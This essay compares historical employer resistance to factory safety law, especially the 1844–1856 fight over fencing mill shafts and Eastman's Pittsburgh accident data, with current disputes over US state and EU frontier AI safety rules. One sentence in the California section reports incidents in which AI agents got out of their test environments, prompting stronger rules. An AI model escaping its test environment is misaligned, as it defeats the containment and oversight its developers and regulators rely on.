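# What the History of Resistance to Workplace Safety Law Predicts About Dismissals of AI Risk

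## Workplace safety law and the AI rules now in dispute

Workplace safety law requires employers to protect workers from machinery, dust, chemicals, fire and other dangers of the job. Britain began passing such laws in the 1830s, American states followed about forty years later, and employers opposed them at nearly every step. They argued that careful workers did not get hurt, that sensible owners already took precautions, that the expense would ruin the trade, and that nobody had shown the harm to be real. Opponents of legal safety duties for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make arguments that sound similar. The earlier employers were wrong, but how strongly that suggests people who dismiss AI risk are wrong too depends on the details of both disputes, starting with what the laws require.

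### Factory law, 1833 to 1970

Britain's earliest Factory Acts, from 1802 and 1819, had almost no enforcement. The Factory Act of 1833 created four state inspectors who could enter a textile mill, question anyone in it and take the owner to court. They mainly enforced the Act's child labor rules, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older ones. In 1844 Parliament also required owners to report serious accidents and to fence their mill-gearing (the shafts, drums and belts that carried power from the engine to the machines). Owners fought the fencing duty for the next twelve years.

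The US Congress largely left factory regulation to the states for most of the following century. Massachusetts passed the first state law on machine guarding in 1877. It required guards on belts, shafts and gears, as well as adequate fire exits. By 1890 nine states had factory inspectors and thirteen required machine guards. An owner's duties therefore depended on which state the factory was in, and states without inspectors had little way of knowing whether owners obeyed the law. From 1911 states also adopted workers' compensation, insurance that pays injured workers regardless of fault.

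President Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970, which set national minimum requirements over this patchwork. The Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes standards for particular hazards, inspects workplaces and fines violators. Where no standard exists, employers still have a "general duty" to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. States may run their own programs if they are at least as effective as the federal one. If an inspector finds people in imminent danger and the employer refuses to act, OSHA cannot close the site itself and has to ask a federal court for an order.

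### What a binding AI requirement would demand

A binding safety requirement is a legal duty to take precautions, or to prove they were taken, with penalties for failure that a voluntary pledge lacks. The best-known pledge in AI is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty leading companies signed in May 2024. Binding requirements and pledges on AI both apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

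*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and pledges and finds four duties in all of them. Developers have to write a safety plan, publish it (with trade secrets redacted if necessary), assess what dangerous things a model can do, and take measures against the risks they find. Most of the nine also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. They differ on two heavier demands. One is that independent outsiders test the model or audit the company. The other is that the developer be able to switch a model off, or that the state be able to order it to.

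California's Senate Bill 1047 had nearly all of this. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million, and to some cheaper models built on top of others. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists the bill's other central requirements as safety testing, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to know who their customers were. According to CSIS, experts thought that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

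Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. Read literally, his objection was that the bill was too narrow. He wrote in his veto message that it focused only on the most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

### The rules in force in December 2026

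A year after the veto, Newsom signed a replacement, S.B. 53, from the same legislative sponsor. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It drops the shutdown duty and makes outside audits optional. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so a company need only disclose whether it used an auditor. The law covers models above the same 10^26 threshold, and only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Newsom had faulted the vetoed bill for being too narrow, yet S.B. 53 is narrower on size, which is some reason to doubt that he gave his main objection in the veto message.

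GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind S.B. 53. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. S.B. 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the grounds for them, and government bodies check the claims.

New York similarly cut back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the state's attorney general sue developers for $10 million to $30 million. Early text also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December omitted both provisions.

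Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit and safety-framework requirements begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The law firm argues that the three states together have set a de facto national standard, because no frontier developer will build a separate model for the other forty-seven.

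The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reaches further. Its heaviest duties on general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add individual smaller models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail where the Act is vague. The Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, but it does not require developers to build an off switch.

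| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit or evaluation | Developer must be able to shut the model down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 72 hours | Annual audit | Yes |
| California S.B. 53 | Signed September 2025 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional | No |
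| Illinois S.B. 315 | Signed July 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | In force since August 2024, in stages | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | No |

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 27. The Omnibus postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. These rules were due in August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products. Headlines about "delay" can mislead. High-risk systems are a separate category from frontier models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also bans additional uses of AI and gives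 the AI Office a larger part in enforcement.

No federal statute covers frontier models, but the White House issued an executive order in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens by refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The order followed Anthropic's restricted release that April of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered making government review compulsory before settling on a "voluntary framework". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies run classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the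 model. The order expressly states that it creates no mandatory license.

It is hard to judge from outside how voluntary this is in practice, because the administration finalized the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On June 12, in the same month as the order, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable, until July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The clearest case of an American government stopping access to a frontier model therefore relied on export-control law rather than an AI safety statute.

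California is moving back toward S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, he ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules. The order revived parts of the bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, include state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most incident reports would be due in 48 hours instead of 15 days (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and Moses notes that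 California bills usually take effect only the following January.

The recommendations would change the kind of law California has. The 1844 Act required mill owners to fence the shaft. S.B. 53 is closer to a rule that owners must publish their fencing policy and report accidents. Moses points out that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

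### Dismissal and criticism

AEI is arguing about which rule to have, whereas to dismiss a risk is to claim that it needs no binding rule at all. The historical comparison can only apply to dismissals. Many people who wanted safe mills thought particular clauses of the Factory Acts were badly drafted, and some of them were right.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) criticizes a particular rule, the legal definition of a "frontier model". It argues that too broad a definition would subject fairly harmless models to rules they do not need, and that the definition should change as the technology does. Someone can accept this argument and still support the law.

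Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, comes much closer to dismissal. He favors "permissionless innovation", which R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, with targeted law for specific abuses. This conditional dismissal rules out general precautionary duties today but leaves room for some rule once a threat is concrete, so its scope depends on what counts as concrete. Calling it a dismissal does not make it wrong, since some risks need no rule.

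In practice this distinction is hard to draw, because a person can criticize every proposed rule without ever supporting one. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, noticed this in writers who agreed that AI could cause mass-casualty disasters but opposed both S.B. 1047 and the RAISE Act, or bills like them. They complained that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, that the state attorney general lacked resources, that fines would be too small for large companies and too large for startups, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib does not say these complaints are false, but they apply to almost any statute. Salib argues that rejecting a bill on such grounds makes sense only for someone who can describe a better one and has reason to think it is coming.

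That test is usable, though events since June 2025 have favored the critics more than Salib expected. The defeat of S.B. 1047 in California led to S.B. 53 within a year. The new law left out the audits and the shutdown duty, and the state's own advisers now want both. At the federal level, Londono (2026) passes the first half of the test in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI proposal. Londono accepts that a federal framework could do good, provided that it overrides the states' laws. The second half is harder because, as Londono also notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), any bill from the new Congress has to get past a president who wants light regulation.

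People who dismissed workplace hazards used four arguments, and the AI debate has a version of each. The competence argument is that careless or unskilled people cause the harm, so the machine or system itself needs no rule. The common-sense argument is that sensible people already take the precautions that matter, so a law would add only paperwork. The cost argument is that compliance will ruin firms or hand the trade to rivals in the next town or another country. The unproven-harm argument is that there should be no rule until somebody has demonstrated the damage. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says a thing is dangerous and lets its owner carry on in the meantime.

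## The dispute over fencing mill shafts, 1844 to 1856

British mill owners used all four arguments in their twelve-year fight against the 1844 fencing duty. They lost in the courts, but in 1856 Parliament rewrote the duty on terms they had helped to settle.

### How a shaft caught people

A mill's steam engine turned a long horizontal shaft, usually hung near the ceiling, with drums fixed along it. Belts, which workers called straps, ran from the drums down to the machines. Straps slipped and broke, and workers often put them back while the shaft was still turning. A strap that came off its drum could land on the bare shaft, coil round it and drag up whoever was holding the other end. A shaft could also catch a loose sleeve or neckcloth. The speeds given in accident reports range from 90 to 160 turns a minute. The only way to stop a shaft was to run to the engine and stop it.

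According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Oldham MP John Cobbett told the House of Commons in April 1856 about the death of Luke Carter, aged eighteen. Carter was standing on part of his spinning machine, holding a broken strap while a workmate joined the ends. The strap caught him and carried him up to the shaft, which whirled him round and killed him. The government sub-inspector who investigated thought that a strap-hook would have prevented the accident. This piece of iron, fixed beside the drum, caught a falling strap and held it clear of the shaft. The shaft was almost eight and a half feet from the floor, and magistrates dismissed the case against the mill because they held that no accident could happen at that height.

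### The seven-foot exemption

The 1844 Act required "all parts" of the mill-gearing to be "securely fenced". It specified no height and let owners choose the kind of fence. The law was looser about the machines themselves. An inspector who thought a machine dangerous had to give notice, and the owner could then take the question to arbitrators.

For ten years the inspectors did not apply the clause to horizontal shafts more than seven feet up. A parliamentary committee had suggested that height in 1841, and the owners, managers and workers whom inspectors interviewed that year all agreed that lower shafts needed boxing. One inspector, Saunders, even said that higher shafts could not cause accidents. Then reports came in of deaths and maimings from shafts eight, nine and ten feet up. The Home Secretary, Lord Palmerston, asked the inspectors to explain themselves, and on January 31, 1854 they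 announced that they would enforce the whole clause.

They did not keep to this. The table draws on the circulars that MPs read out in 1856 and on reports in Household Words, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited.

| Date | What owners heard about shafts above seven feet |
|---|---|
| 1844 to January 1854 | In practice, no fence needed |
| January 31, 1854 | Fence every shaft |
| March 15, 1854 | Casing suspended; owners should try precautions such as strap-hooks |
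| January 1855 | Fence every horizontal shaft at any height; hooks alone are not enough |
| March 3, 1856 | No casing needed; hooks or something equally good will do |
| By April 1856 | The senior inspector, Leonard Horner, advertises that hooks as such are not compulsory |

In Scotland, meanwhile, the inspector was not asking for casing above seven feet. An owner with mills in two districts could reasonably have been unsure what the law required. Cobbett defended the inspectors by arguing that they had only ever asked for secure fencing, in the words of the Act, and that owners had misread this as an order to box everything in. That is partly true, but it does not explain why inspectors accepted hooks one year and found them inadequate the next.

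### The National Association of Factory Occupiers

Owners had begun to organize within weeks of the first circular. According to Yarmie's *Employers' Organizations in Mid-Victorian England*, eighty-five delegates from forty-two towns went to the Home Office and asked the government to repeal both the overhead fencing duty and factory inspection. Asking to end inspection went far beyond criticizing a badly written clause, because a fencing duty has little effect if nobody inspects the mills. Robert Hyde Greg, a former MP for Manchester, assured Palmerston that shafts seven feet up could not cause accidents. Cobbett wrote that hardly a week later a man lost an arm in a mill near Lancaster that belonged to Greg's brother, in an accident that a strap-hook might have prevented.

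The delegates obtained the compromise of March 1854. When the government withdrew it the following January, the local groups merged into the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which held its founding meeting in Manchester on April 17, 1855. Its members claimed to employ at least 250,000 people. A resolution quoted in Household Words set the fund at £5,000, to come from a levy of two shillings for each horsepower of a member's engines. The fund would defend members whom the inspectors prosecuted and pay their penalties. Sir George Grey, by then Home Secretary, called the Association a "combination to resist the law". The Association dropped the promise to pay penalties that August, after the magazine had drawn attention to it.

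Prosecution was not much of a threat. After a young man died at Oldham in November 1854, five magistrates heard the case against the mill, and three of them owned unfenced machinery themselves. Household Words reported from Horner's account that they dismissed the case without giving a reason. Another bench convicted an owner after a similar death and imposed the lowest penalty, £10. The magazine had said earlier that a firm which negligently killed a neighbor's horse would have had to pay £40 to £60.

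The Association also gained a famous advocate in Harriet Martineau, who had made her name with stories that taught political economy and had written for Dickens's magazine, *Household Words*, until early 1855. That autumn she wrote a long article for the *Westminster Review* against the inspectors. Its editor, John Chapman, thought the *Household Words* articles "foolish", but he also thought that some owners were breaking the law and that Martineau was too bitter about Horner, according to the Martineau Society's *Continued Journalism; Last Arrangements (1855)* (2023). He asked for changes, and she took the article elsewhere. The Association published it as *The Factory Controversy: A Warning Against Meddling Legislation*. *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* (Fielding and Smith, 1970) reports that the Association paid her a hundred guineas. It also identifies Dickens's assistant Henry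 Morley as the writer of the magazine's articles.

Martineau argued that shafts killed very few people, fewer in proportion than any other occupation did, and that most of the registered injuries, such as cut fingers, were so slight that nobody would have noticed them outside a factory register. She said the owners were defying only the inspectors' reading of the law, not the law itself, and that the inspectors understood mills less well than the owners did. In her view, a worker who went above seven feet, even in the course of the job, took responsibility for the risk, and a state that fenced shafts to protect such people might as well bar windows and fence trees. She also argued that trying to enforce the clause would drive manufacturers out of business. Her position on the meaning of the law was defensible when she wrote, since one judge later read the clause the same way. Her other arguments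 depended on facts that could be checked, and by 1855 the inspectors had checked several of them.

### Fire, falling hooks and the price of casing

A speaker at a large Manchester meeting in 1854 predicted that casing the shafts would burn the mills down. He said owners would need miles of wooden casing, cotton dust would collect inside it, and a spark would make the fiber "ignite like gunpowder" and carry fire from shaft to shaft. Howell, the inspector for a district that included Cheshire, checked for dust at a factory in Hyde, near Manchester, that had cased several hundred feet of shafting in wood. He watched as a length that had been up for more than six months was taken down, and found the inside as free of dust as on the day it was installed (Household Words' *Fencing with Humanity* quotes his report). One length of casing in one well-run mill doesn't show that casing could never catch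 fire, but it is evidence against the claim that dust would get in, on which the speaker based his prediction that a spark would "inevitably" destroy the mill. Martineau, writing after the Hyde test, repeated the fire warning on the word of an insurance agent. Morley rightly asked what insurance companies actually charged mills that had fenced their shafts, but neither writer gave an answer.

Owners made the same sort of claim about strap-hooks. The engineer William Fairbairn, whom Martineau cited, thought the hooks would increase the danger by pulling things down on people's heads. In the Commons, an MP named Kirk said the hooks in his own mill would have broken and fallen on the workers if the iron had not been especially good. Another MP, Muntz, said that if the drums were fenced, a man would only have his brains dashed out against the fence instead of the ceiling. The economist Albert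 Hirschman later used the term "perversity thesis" for this kind of claim, that a remedy makes the harm worse.

The evidence on hooks was much better than the evidence on casing. Redgrave, the inspector for Yorkshire, had about 2,000 factories in his district, and some 1,500 used hooks to some extent, many for years. According to Household Words, he had received no report in six months of an accident caused by a strap coiling round a shaft or by a hook. The inspectors jointly said that they knew of no coiling accident in any district where owners had put the hooks up as recommended. In the spring of 1856 a boy of about sixteen died in a Bradford mill that had fitted hooks everywhere except on the drum where he was working. Kirk may well have been right about iron, but his point is a reason to buy good iron rather than to reject hooks.

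On cost, the owners' first complaint was that enclosing every shaft would put them to "great expense" for no purpose. Martineau raised this to a choice between the factory law and the textile trade. "Our manufactures must cease", she wrote, or the law as Horner read it must give way. The inspector for Scotland, Sir John Kincaid, had collected some actual bills, which Household Words printed:

| Length cased | Total cost | Cost per foot |
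|---|---|---|
| 350 feet | £6 | about 4 pence |
| 251 feet | £8 4s. | about 8 pence |
| 324 feet, in iron | £16 4s. | 1 shilling |

At these prices a mile of shafting would cost between about £90 and £265 to enclose. The largest mills had several miles, so a big owner might have faced a bill of several hundred pounds. That is well above what Morley's example suggests, but it would hardly have ended the cotton trade. It was also far more than a £10 fine, so an owner who looked only at the money had little reason to enclose a long shaft. Hooks were much cheaper, and in one fatal case they would have cost "a very few shillings".

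By the time the question reached Parliament, the owners' spokesmen were no longer predicting ruin. Lord John Manners, who opposed them, pointed out in April 1856 that their leader had not claimed that hooks were hard to fit or that making gearing safe would cost very much.

### "Prudent persons"

In 1854 the delegates told the government that shafts held little danger for "prudent persons", a phrase Household Words was still mocking weeks later. The next year's meeting blamed disobedient workers, and Martineau wrote of men who "climb up to the death". All three were making the competence argument, which fits some of the cases. In October 1855, Michael Lacey was on a ladder in a mill near Wigan, holding a strap clear of the shaft while another man tightened it. Some girls teased him for an apple, he leaned over to throw the stalk at them, and the shaft caught his sleeve and killed him. He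 was careless for a second or two, but his job had put him on the ladder, next to a bare shaft turning 160 times a minute.

The seven-foot rule assumed that workers stood on the floor, but those who mended straps, oiled bearings and whitewashed ceilings did not. Morley added that many of the maimed were experienced hands whom their employers had promoted for being steady and careful. The royal commission of 1833 had already refused to accept carelessness as an excuse in the case of children. Even MPs who wanted the fencing conceded much of the argument about carelessness. One of them, Hardy, said that workers' carelessness caused almost all mill accidents, and that Parliament should still prevent as many as it could. The argument can be largely true without settling whether to fence the shafts.

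Owners also said that good employers were already doing what was needed. When the owners' bill came before the Commons in February 1856, Kirk called the existing precautions "quite sufficient" (Hansard).

Milner Gibson, a Manchester MP, said that owners had every interest in protecting their workers and would do all they could. The government had in effect tested this argument from March 1854 to January 1855, when it let owners choose their own precautions. Few owners in Lancashire did anything, and Morley reported that accidents were as frequent as before. Most Yorkshire owners, however, had fitted hooks without much pressure. The argument was therefore right about Yorkshire, where a legal duty would have cost owners little, but wrong about Lancashire, where owners were fighting the duty.

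The Association also made what amounts to the unproven-harm argument. It wanted the judges to decide whether a shaft that had never hurt anyone must count as "securely fenced", even if similar shafts in other mills had killed people. On this reading an owner could leave a shaft bare until it injured someone, and that injury would be the proof that it needed fencing. Morley called this a quibble, but the Home Office had come close to adopting it. In a circular of March 1854 it said that the best proof of a sufficient precaution would be "the absence of accidents hereafter". In January 1855 the government told the inspectors not to wait for an accident before prosecuting. Palmerston said the object of the law was "to prevent accidents, not to punish for them".

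Martineau's side also argued that no special statute was needed because injured people could already sue under the common law, the rules made by judges. Morley answered that judges had developed these rules before steam engines and could not have foreseen the machines. A simpler answer is that a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a worker or a widow has to bring it against an employer backed by the Association's £5,000.

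### Forty-two deaths among 700,000 workers

According to Household Words, the chairman of the 1855 meeting answered the casualty reports by citing accident rates. He said that the mills employed about 700,000 people and that accidents killed 42 of them a year and hurt about 4,000, so that one worker in 175 had an accident and one in about 17,000 died. That is 6 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. He also said that coal mines were far worse, and that a government losing an army in the Crimea had no business lecturing mill owners.

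The arithmetic is correct, and the comparison with mining was fair within limits. But most of the 700,000 never touched a strap, and nobody counted the people who worked near the shafts. If, for illustration, they were one worker in twenty and suffered all the deaths, their rate would be 120 per 100,000, twenty times the average.

Deaths were also a small part of the harm. One half-yearly report from the inspectors listed 21 people killed and about 660 who had lost part of a hand, lost an arm or a leg, broken a bone or suffered a serious head injury. That is about 190 serious injuries per 100,000 workers a year. At that rate, someone who worked in the mills for thirty years had roughly a one in eighteen chance of such an injury. The average also included mills that had fitted hooks, so it understated the risk in mills whose owners had refused to.

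Martineau narrowed the count further, to deaths caused by shafts alone, and arrived at eleven a year, or twelve in some passages, which is under 2 per 100,000. Morley called this sleight of hand in Household Words, but on this point she was nearer the truth than he was. The quarrel was about shafts, and the inspectors' report listed six deaths and thirteen mutilations from them in half a year, or twelve deaths a year, as a footnote in Fielding and Smith shows. She was wrong, though, to leave out the mutilations, which were about twice as common, and to write at one point as if twelve were the total for all factory machinery, when that total was about forty.

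Morley's own most striking figures were misleading. In April 1854 he listed the harm from three years of the seven-foot exemption as 106 lives, 142 hands or arms and 1,287 fingers lost, along with 1,340 broken bones, 559 injured heads and 8,282 other injuries. He called the loss of life the "direct result" of not enforcing the Act above seven feet. The entries add up to about 3,900 a year, nearly the total number of accidents from mill machinery of every kind, much of which stood on the floor. Fencing every overhead shaft in the country would have prevented only a small part of these accidents.

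Household Words was partisan in this dispute. It supported enforcing the law and described the injuries in as much detail as it could, and Morley defended his right to be angry about deaths he thought avoidable. It also praised good employers, sometimes at length. Fielding and Smith, after comparing the articles with the pamphlet, judge Dickens and Morley "well informed, restrained, and accurate". Their judgment seems right about costs, hooks and the Association's finances, but too generous about the casualty list.

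Morley replied to the chairman that the law should step in even if there were only one preventable accident a year in the whole country. Taken literally, this would justify any expense. His own articles already contained the better reply, which was that a few shillings' worth of iron prevented most of the strap accidents, and that at that price it was worth preventing six deaths per 100,000, or even two.

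### The courts and then Parliament

By April 1856 the Court of Queen's Bench, one of the highest in England, had ruled that the Act required owners to fence mill shafts whatever the circumstances. The case began when an accident in a mill whose shafts ran seven feet up led to a lawsuit against the owner. The first judge read the Act literally, and the owner lost. At a second trial Mr. Justice Cresswell held that shafts out of the workers' reach complied with the law, but Lord Campbell overruled him in the Queen's Bench.

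This defeat gave the owners their best argument, because no mill could obey the law as the court now read it. Nobody can encase a drum, since the strap has to run on it, and Horner himself had said that it was impossible to fence all mill-gearing securely. Colonel Wilson Patten, the Lancashire MP who brought in the owners' bill, used this argument and also pointed to the inspectors' changing instructions. He described a Preston owner named Miller who had spent heavily on safety and hung several miles of shafting out of reach, but would still be liable for any accident. He also described a mill he had seen where the inspector had ordered the owner to fence harmless shafts, while the dangerous machine below them was a matter for arbitration. These were fair points, and Sir George Grey, who had accused the Association of combining to resist the law, agreed that the law was uncertain and that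 owners should not have to put up with it.

Patten proposed treating gearing like any other machine, with a notice from the inspector and then arbitration if the owner objected. Cobbett replied that arbitration did not work, because an owner could ignore the arbitrators' decision and face a penalty only if somebody was hurt. Grey took up this objection, and the amended bill made such decisions enforceable. It also kept the absolute duty to fence gearing that children and young persons were likely to come into contact with. Lord Stanley, who sponsored the bill with Patten, defended this distinction by saying that one could expect more caution from a skilled adult.

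The bill's opponents suspected that the owners wanted to get rid of factory law altogether. The delegates' request in 1854 gave them some reason to think so, but they never had the votes to stop the bill. According to Hansard, the Commons voted 207 to 50 on May 22, 1856 against Cobbett's attempt to put it off. He then moved to extend the absolute duty from children and young persons to "any" person and lost by 169 to 33, but Hardy persuaded Patten to add women.

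Cobbett's last attempt was a clause requiring strap-hooks, on a plan that the Leeds manufacturer James Marshall had suggested in 1841. It would have answered the complaint that the law was vague, since every owner would have known exactly what to install. The MPs who had made that complaint all spring now objected that it was absurd for Parliament to prescribe one device. Sir Charles Wood had seen cases where a hook would not have helped, and Cheetham said the clause would add to the danger. The House rejected it without a count.

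In the House of Lords, Lord Shaftesbury, who had long campaigned for factory children, worried that the bill left out young men just over eighteen, whom he considered as exposed as anyone. Lord Derby answered that the bill took no real protection from grown men, and that the Lords would not alter the wording because the manufacturers and the Home Secretary had agreed on it (Hansard). The bill passed, and where only men worked near a shaft, the owner now had to fence it only if an inspector objected and the arbitrators agreed.

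Yarmie calls the 1856 Act a "minor victory" for the owners, and it was minor compared with what they had asked for in 1854. Inspection survived, and so did the absolute duty to fence wherever women and children worked. The narrower rule lasted at most twenty-two years. In 1878 Parliament replaced the separate Factory Acts with a single statute, which probably extended the fencing duty to men again. But the list of sections in Education in the UK's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* still separates the machinery that owners had to fence from "other dangerous machinery", whose fencing depended on a notice.

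## The competence argument: accidents are the fault of careless people

In 1854, mill owners told the government that shafts held little danger for "prudent persons," and American manufacturers were still using the same argument against the 1970 Act. The argument is that most accidents involve somebody's mistake, that whoever made the mistake caused the accident, and that workplaces therefore need more careful people, not rules about machines.

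The argument's first step is often true, but its conclusion is still wrong. A mistake usually hurts someone only if something dangerous is within reach, so removing the danger works as well as preventing the mistake, and often better. Suppose workers pass an open gear a million times a year, slip once in every 100,000 passes, and catch a hand in the gear on half of those slips. The gear then crushes five hands a year. Training that halves the slips saves two or three of them. A cover saves all five, even if workers slip just as often. But an investigator who asks only whether the worker slipped will find a slip in every case, and may decide that nothing is wrong with the gear.

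In *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), Crystal Eastman describes the injury of a steelworker she calls Frank Koroshic. In May 1907 he finished his shift near Pittsburgh and knelt beside a punching machine to reach for cotton waste to clean his hands. He leaned on a greasy platform, and his hand slid into a fast-turning wheel, which crushed it. An iron box covered the wheel to within two or three inches of the floor. Eastman, who defended most injured workers, thought this one simply heedless, but a box that reached the floor would have saved his hand.

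The royal commission on factories had replied to this argument in 1833 that adults do not lose limbs on purpose. Workers beside a shaft already have a strong reason to be careful, so if they still get hurt, lecturing or fining them is unlikely to help much. A penalty may well change what the owner does, since the owner doesn't risk losing an arm.

### Three defenses in court

American judges built the competence argument into the law of negligence. An injured worker could sue, but the employer had three defenses, which Eastman, a lawyer, explained in her 1910 speech *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability*. Contributory negligence meant that workers who had been careless in any degree got nothing, however gross the employer's own negligence. The fellow-servant rule made workers bear the risk of their colleagues' mistakes. Assumption of risk meant that workers who took a job accepted its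 ordinary dangers, and also any the employer had negligently created, such as a missing guard, if they knew about them and stayed on. The more obvious a hazard was, the weaker the worker's claim became, because the worker could hardly deny having noticed it.

Eastman found that half the families of married men killed at work around Pittsburgh received nothing from the employer or only funeral expenses, and only a quarter received more than $500, or eight to ten months' pay for a typical breadwinner. Families also lost when the worker was blameless. In October 1906 an overloaded storage floor fell on a laborer whom Eastman calls Adam Rogalas and killed him. A building inspector testified that the floor's supports were obviously inadequate. Rogalas's widow, who had four children and was expecting a fifth, refused an offer of $400 and sued. The judge instructed the jury to find for the company.

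### 526 deaths in Pittsburgh

Eastman had gone to Pittsburgh in 1907 for the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of working life sponsored by the Russell Sage Foundation. Superintendents and claim agents there almost always told her that 95 percent of their accidents were due to the carelessness of the man who got hurt, and most of the city's business and professional men believed it. She tested this claim against the 526 deaths from work accidents in Allegheny County between July 1906 and June 1907. Of those killed, 195 worked in steel, 125 on the railroads and 71 in mines.

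She used the coroner's files, including testimony from the inquests, and visited the families. In 191 cases she also had the employer's record. The evidence was good enough to judge responsibility for 410 of the deaths, which came from 377 accidents.

| Who was responsible | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the employer, or a foreman or superintendent | 113 | 30% |
| Only the victim or fellow workers | 105 | 28% |
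| Both sides | 60 | 16% |
| Neither | 99 | 26% |

The victim bore some responsibility in 132 of the 410 deaths, or 32 percent, and sole responsibility in 68, or 17 percent. Even the 32 percent overstates carelessness. Twenty-two of the 132 were new to the job, many of them immigrants who could not follow a warning in English. Thirteen were boys. One, a fifteen-year-old eight hours into a thirteen-hour night shift, fell asleep in a wheelbarrow during a break, and the arm of a ladle struck and killed him. Four victims had a physical weakness such as epilepsy, and eight were drunk. Eastman counted the remaining 85, or 21 percent of all the deaths, as careless in the ordinary sense.

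Her method had biases in both directions. The witnesses at an inquest worked for the company, and they often included the dead man's foreman, who had good reason to blame him. That would have inflated the share of accidents she attributed to victims. But she was campaigning for a new compensation law, and she charged employers with some failures they could hardly have prevented, such as the breaking of a sound-looking chain. She also studied only deaths, while the managers were talking about all accidents. Still, no plausible correction gets to 95 percent. Blaming workers for every accident in the table that was not solely the employer's fault, including the 99 for which she found nobody responsible, would bring the total to 70 percent, and this would count fellow workers' mistakes as well as the victims' own.

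It is fairly clear how managers reached the higher number. Alfred Hopkins was fourteen, and his foreman regularly let him put a slipped belt back on a moving shaft. In October 1906 he tried it while alone in the room, and the shaft killed him. When Eastman asked the company for the cause, its office replied that the shaft was between eight and nine feet up, "so accident must have been due to carelessness". Half a century earlier, the magistrates in Luke Carter's case had reasoned in much the same way about a shaft at that height.

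Another company blamed Nicholas Kost, a Greek immigrant who was washing windows beside the track of an overhead crane. The general foreman had suggested leaving those windows until Sunday, when the crane would be idle, but Kost's own foreman had other windows to clean that day. The crane had no signal and ran quietly. Its driver called out a warning every time he passed that day except the last, and that time Kost was not looking. Kost and the driver both lapsed, but either foreman could have made both lapses harmless by changing the schedule.

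Eastman also argued that the pace of work caused much of the remaining carelessness. A mill superintendent told her that English steel mills stopped for meals, while American ones never stopped, and that a halt of even three minutes required a detailed report. "Under this kind of a drive, how can anybody be careful?" he asked. She had no figures on how many of the 85 would have lived in a slower mill, so this part of her case rests on testimony.

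### Heinrich's 88 percent

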